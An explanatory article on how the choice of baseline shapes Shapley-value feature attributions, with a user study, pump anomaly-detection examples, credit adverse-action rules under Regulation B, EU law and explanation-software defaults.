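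The chart was based on one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features. The screen looked the same for all of them. The table gives each version's result on a deletion test, where lower is better, and odds ratios for clarity and confidence. The clarity ratio compares each version with the average version, so 1.52 means that the odds of calling the explanation clear were 1.52 times those for the average version. The confidence ratio compares each version with no explanation.

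| How absent features are filled in | Deletion test | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniformly random values | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Whole cases from the population | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature separately from the population | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Cases similar on the present features | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Constructed cases with a different outcome | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
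| Real cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the worst clarity rating. The good deletion score would be expected if the test removed features by setting them to zero. None of the standard measures of explanation quality was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although designers usually assume such explanations are easier to follow.

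No version made participants' decisions measurably more accurate. The estimates are too rough to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and most participants were not professionals. Several versions made participants more confident, which is worrying without a measurable gain in accuracy.

The clarity ratings offer some support for the idea that readers assume a comparison with a normal case when they aren't told what the comparison is. Readers rated zeros and uniformly random values, which ignore what is usual, as confusing. They rated drawing each feature separately from the population as clearest, even though it can combine values that no real person has. This may be partly because the screen showed how common each value was, one feature at a time. A sentence like "Age value of 70 is high" also naturally means high compared with other people's ages.

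Baselines drawn from real cases with a chosen range of predictions also did poorly, although several theorists recommend something similar, such as comparing a refused applicant with approved ones. Such a comparison may make sense only to readers who know it is being made. The experiment can't settle this, because participants weren't asked what they thought each case was being compared with.

### When the baseline has to be normal

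An anomaly detector scores how unusual each input is, so the natural baseline is a normal case, which shows how the input differs from an ordinary one. Martino and Tschiatschek cite an example from particle physics, where physicists search for rare collisions among ordinary ones called "background events". Bardhan and colleagues found that averaging over background events could give more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

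A hypothetical example of a pump shows how badly a baseline of zero can work here. The pump normally runs at 60°C with a vibration of 2 millimetres per second, and the standard deviations are 5°C and 0.5 millimetres per second. The detector divides each reading's distance from its usual value by the standard deviation, squares the result and adds the two squares. Today the pump is at 62°C with a vibration of 4 millimetres per second, so its anomaly score is 0.16 + 16 = 16.16, almost all of it from the vibration.

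| Baseline | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both readings | −143.84 | 0 |
| The usual readings | +0.16 | +16 |
| A sample of normal readings | −0.84 | +15 |

With a baseline of zero, the vibration gets no blame because 0 and 4 are equally far from the usual value, so the detector scores them as equally abnormal. The temperature gets a huge negative score because 0°C would be extremely unusual for a running pump. Both normal baselines correctly attribute the anomaly to the vibration.

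But there can be more than one normal case. Suppose another detector monitors a pump whose speed and flow, each measured as a percentage of its maximum, normally match. The detector's anomaly score is the square of the difference between them, so a pump running at a speed of 80 with a flow of 40 scores 1,600. If the baseline is a normal pump at 80 and 80, the flow gets all 1,600 points. If it is 40 and 40, the speed gets them all, and if it is 60 and 60, each gets 800. All three baselines have an anomaly score of zero, so the score provides no basis for choosing among them.

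An engineer could go further by planting faults. Blocking the outlet on a working pump lowers the flow, and a good explanation should then identify the low flow as the cause. Repeating this with many known faults would show which reference pump most often leads the engineer to the faulty part. Nobody can plant the true reason for refusing a loan this way, because the applicant's values are all genuine and the formula uses all of them. An experimenter can measure how much the explanation changes with the baseline, or whether a baseline suits a question someone has already asked, but neither measurement shows which people a refused applicant should be compared with.

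## Baselines in credit law and explanation software

Lenders in the United States have to choose a comparison anyway, because federal law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. The rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Guidance on following it comes from the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. (The bureau, or CFPB, is the federal agency for consumer finance.)

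The commentary describes two ways of picking reasons from a scoring system but requires neither. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. Following the commentary in good faith protects a lender from civil liability, whichever average it uses.

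Both serve as baselines, although they aren't called that. On a traditional scorecard, an applicant gets separate points for each factor, and the points add up to the score. The applicant's points for a factor minus the average points for that factor in some group are exactly the factor's Shapley value when that group is the background sample.

The commentary's method averages applicants' points rather than their characteristics, and the two can give different results. Suppose a scorecard gives 30 points for an income of at least 50,000 dollars and none for less. If five applicants earn 30,000, 35,000, 40,000, 45,000 and 150,000 dollars, only the last gets the points, so the average score is 6, and the applicant earning 40,000 is 6 points below it. But the mean income is 60,000 dollars, which scores 30 points, so with mean income as the baseline, the same applicant's income would be assigned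 −30.

Here is the refused applicant under the two methods. The figures for applicants who just passed are invented, like the rest of the lender's data:

| | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Attribution | Average of all applicants | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −10 | 60 | −20 |
| Debt ratio | 35 | 24 | −22 | 30 | −10 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.6 | −6 | 1 | 0 |
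| Years of history | 4 | 5 | −3 | 8 | −12 |
| Score, and sum of attributions | 67 | 108 | −41 | 109 | −42 |

A letter with two reasons would name debt and income under the first method, and income and credit history under the second. The CFPB does not set a number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. This lender's model has only four features, so a long letter would mention nearly all of them under either method. If a model had twenty features, the choice of baseline would determine which ones the letter mentioned.

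The second method uses a statistical norm. The first is only partly statistical, because the lender sets the pass mark but the averages depend on which applicants score near it.

Two other requirements affect the choice of baseline indirectly. The reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored, and conditional sampling can break this rule because it can attribute influence to features the model never uses. The lender also can't leave out a principal reason for the refusal, but which reasons are principal depends on the baseline, so nobody can check whether the lender has complied until someone has chosen one.

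When a loan officer, rather than a scoring system, makes the decision, the commentary specifies no comparison group. The reasons must relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed, and the officer decides what counts as normal for those factors.

### Where the rule came from

The Federal Reserve Board used to write Regulation B. It issued a press release in October 1982, *Regulation B interpretations adopted and three previously proposed amendments withdrawn*. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity; Revision of Regulation B; Official Staff Commentary* (1985) proposed a revised regulation together with a staff commentary, 32 years before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP.

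The commentary specifies whom to compare the applicant with, but it assumes that each factor has its own score, perhaps because the framework is old. In a model made of decision trees, a factor may not have its own score, because its effect depends on the other factors. Shapley values can assign each factor a share of such a model's result, but they don't determine the comparison group.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21, but the current commentary still describes both comparison groups. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three principal changes, none of which concerns how lenders select reasons. The CFPB removed provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, which means harming a protected group through a policy that looks neutral. It also narrowed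 the rule against discouraging applicants and restricted for-profit lenders' special credit programs. Two organizations sued over the changes on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

### Points lost from an ideal applicant

Lenders also use a third comparison. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo write that it is common to use a reference with high feature values, typically at or near the maximum. On a scorecard where higher values earn more points, this amounts to counting how many points the applicant fell short of the maximum on each factor.

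Suppose again that the lender's applicants earn up to 100,000 dollars, with debt ratios as low as 10 percent and credit histories as long as 16 years. An ideal applicant, with the best of each and no late payments, scores 228. Relative to this ideal, the refused applicant loses 60 points on income, 50 on debt, 36 on credit history and 15 on late payments.

This baseline is a prescriptive norm, since it represents the best possible borrower rather than a typical one. An advantage over using the average is that common faults can't disappear from the explanation. The late payment counts for 15 points here, but for nothing against an average applicant who has also paid late once.

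Counting from the maximum also makes ordinary features look like faults. Suppose an applicant is average except for having made two late payments instead of one. The applicant scores 94, so the lender refuses the loan. Compared with all applicants, the only reason is late payments, at −15. Compared with the maximum, the applicant loses 40 points on income, 40 on debt, 30 on late payments and 24 on credit history. The letter would list an average income and an average debt ratio ahead of late payments, the only unusual feature. These results do not seem "substantially similar" to those of the all-applicants method.

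The ranking also depends on where the scale ends. If the ideal applicant earned $80,000 instead of $100,000, the first refused applicant would lose 40 points on income, and debt would become the main reason.

Nair and colleagues think a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable than the maximum. But they also want the reference to be someone the lender would approve, and the lender might reject a median applicant. With the median income, the invented lender's baseline scored only 89.

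They also consider the closest applicant who would be approved, which shows the refused person the smallest changes needed for approval. They see two difficulties. The line between approval and refusal is itself estimated from data, and the reference changes from person to person, which may be hard to explain to customers.

A third difficulty appears when the lender varies only one feature, an option they suggest because some features are easier to change than others. The refused applicant would score exactly 105 if income alone changed to 78,000 dollars, or if the debt ratio alone changed to 16 percent. Income gets all 38 points of blame against the first reference and debt gets them all against the second, so the choice of which feature to vary determines the reason for the refusal.

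### Two groups of people who just passed

The commentary's first method still leaves a choice among the people who just passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* measured how much that choice matters, using simulated credit files. A model refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. Each of five runs took 400 of the refused applicants and compared each one with 50 people whose risk was at or slightly below the cutoff. One version drew the 50 at random, and the other picked those most similar to the applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sorted the two into the same final branch.

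Switching from random to similar reference people changed the main reason for 32 percent of the refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation, while keeping the same reference people, changed the main reason for only about 7 percent.

One applicant shows how this happens. The attributions below are in log odds of default, so positive numbers count against the applicant:

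| | Applicant | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Has an account 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% do | All do |
| Age of oldest account (months) | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| Attribution to late accounts | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution to revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Attribution to age of accounts | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
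| Total gap | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Among people who also have late accounts, lateness is less unusual, and the share of the credit limit the applicant uses stands out instead. This closely follows the abnormality principle. The applicant is an extreme case, chosen for the large change, but the 32 percent figure covers all the refused applicants in the experiment.

The applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet against the random group its age is the second most important reason for the refusal. The simulation's designers built in a rule that makes new files less risky when people use a lot of their credit, so this isn't evidence about real borrowers, but it does show how a short reason can mislead. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and a notice can give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period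 of residence". If a letter gave this applicant "age of accounts" as a reason, the natural reading would be that the accounts were too new.

A lender with the right comparison group still has to decide how to word the letter. The simulation treats a person's credit limit, balance and share of credit in use as one unit, because any two of them determine the third. When that unit is the main reason, the letter could cite either a high balance or a low limit.

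### European law

EU law requires explanations of some automated decisions but doesn't name a comparison group. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

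The court came closest to naming a baseline when it suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation compares a person with an altered version of the same person, as Nair and colleagues do with their nearest approved applicant. The suggestion doesn't specify which data to alter.

### What software does by default

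If developers don't choose a baseline, their software may supply one. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool for explaining models, calculates one by clustering the input data, according to AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*. It uses K-means, a standard clustering method, or K-prototypes, which can also handle categories such as occupation. The norm is therefore statistical, but cluster centres are composite cases. Hwang and colleagues found that using them can make explanations differ from those based on the full data.

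For users who choose their own baseline, the same page recommends one "with very low information content" for many purposes. Its example is an average case, made from the mean or median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature. This confuses absence with normality. Unlike a black picture, which may contain little information, an average applicant contains a great deal of information about who applies, so calling that baseline uninformative makes it sound more neutral than it is.

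AWS illustrates its advice with college admissions. A college might explain why it accepted an applicant by comparing that person with an average applicant, and why it rejected one by comparing that person with others "from similar demographic backgrounds". Each comparison is sensible, but a college that used both would hold accepted and rejected applicants to different norms, and its explanations for the rejected applicants would leave out any disadvantage they shared with their group.

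A lender would have further reason to be careful with this advice. Neither of the commentary's two methods compares applicants with their demographic peers, and doing so can give quite different results, as it did for the refused applicant's late payment. The CFPB's rule against discrimination also covers all dealings between lenders and applicants. As an example of unequal treatment, it describes a lender that gives men more comprehensive information than women in a similar position. If a lender compared men only with men and women only with women, a man and a woman with identical finances could get different reasons for the same refusal. The commentary doesn't discuss that case.

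Other software adopts other norms:

- **The SHAP library** makes users of KernelSHAP supply their own background sample. Its method for decision trees can run without one, and then relies on how many training cases went down each branch, so the norm is the training data.
- **Captum**, a library for neural networks built with PyTorch, uses zeros for integrated gradients if the user gives no baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that zeros are the reference in many implementations of gradient methods. The norm therefore depends on how the developer coded the data.
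- **Google's Vertex AI** has let users leave the baseline out, in which case the service picks one. The norm is then Google's choice, unless the user looks into it.

Lenders usually have repayment data only for people they lent to, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out. In its simulation, an earlier lending policy had accepted 69 percent of applicants, of whom 3.3 percent defaulted, compared with 8.7 percent of all applicants. A model trained on past borrowers therefore has a background sample of people who passed an earlier screening. A developer might describe this sample as "the population" when it is a group-specific baseline.

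### Who chooses, and who finds out

In the cases above, the lender, one of its developers or the company that wrote the software chooses the baseline, and the applicant has no say. The lender can set the norm years in advance, because the commentary allows it to calculate the average scores while developing the system and keep using them. If incomes have risen since then, a new applicant whose income is below the current average may look normal.

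US law doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it used. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it can list just "income" on the notice. The applicant then has to guess whether the income was low compared with ordinary applicants, with people who just passed, or only with the maximum. An applicant who assumes the first will be misled if the lender used the maximum.

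Newer rules give applicants more information, but not necessarily the baseline used to judge them. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to disclose when AI plays a part in decisions that affect customers. According to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, banks will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose record wrongly shows a late payment, but one whose record is accurate would see, for example, an income of $40,000 and still not know what the bank had compared it with.

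Secrecy about the baseline also makes abuse harder to detect, because a chosen background can make a sensitive feature look unimportant.

A lender could explain its baseline simply, in a letter saying that the applicant's debt ratio was 35 percent, while people who narrowly qualified averaged 24 percent. This is harder when the lender tailors the reference to each applicant instead of using the same group for everyone, because two customers who compare their letters may find that the lender held them to different standards.

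### A checklist for reporting baselines

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and in July 2026 they proposed a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions or rely on them. It asks researchers to state the choices behind their scores, which the survey sorts into five kinds:

| Choice | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? |
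| Reference | Compared with what? |
| Path | Along what route from the reference to the input? |
| Perturbation distribution | Which nearby cases count as local? |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through a network? |

Not every method involves all five. An explanation of a refused loan would mostly need the first two, for instance that the lender filled in absent features from whole cases, and that those cases came from applicants who narrowly passed.

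The checklist should resolve some apparent disagreements between explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. If two of those explanations used different references, a reader who knows this doesn't have to decide which one is wrong.

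A short label may not be enough. In the simulated credit files, "people who just passed" described both groups of references, yet switching from one group to the other changed the main reason for a third of applicants. A useful entry would also need to specify how the lender picked the people, how many there were and when it collected their data. The number matters because a narrow band above the pass mark can contain very few people. When the same researchers applied their own approval rule to real credit records, they had only 45 to 76 people to draw on in each test.

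The checklist also would not settle which reference to use. A lender could truthfully report that it counts points from the maximum, and it would still cite average incomes as a reason for refusing people. The checklist is meant for research papers, so a refused applicant would benefit only if a regulator or the lender added the same information to the letter.

A lender could also report the results for more than one baseline. The refused applicant's income and debt count against them under both of the commentary's methods, so neither reason depends on which method the lender chooses. The late payment counts against the applicant only in comparison with people who just passed. That doesn't make it a mistaken reason, since late payments are less common among those people than among the lender's applicants in general.
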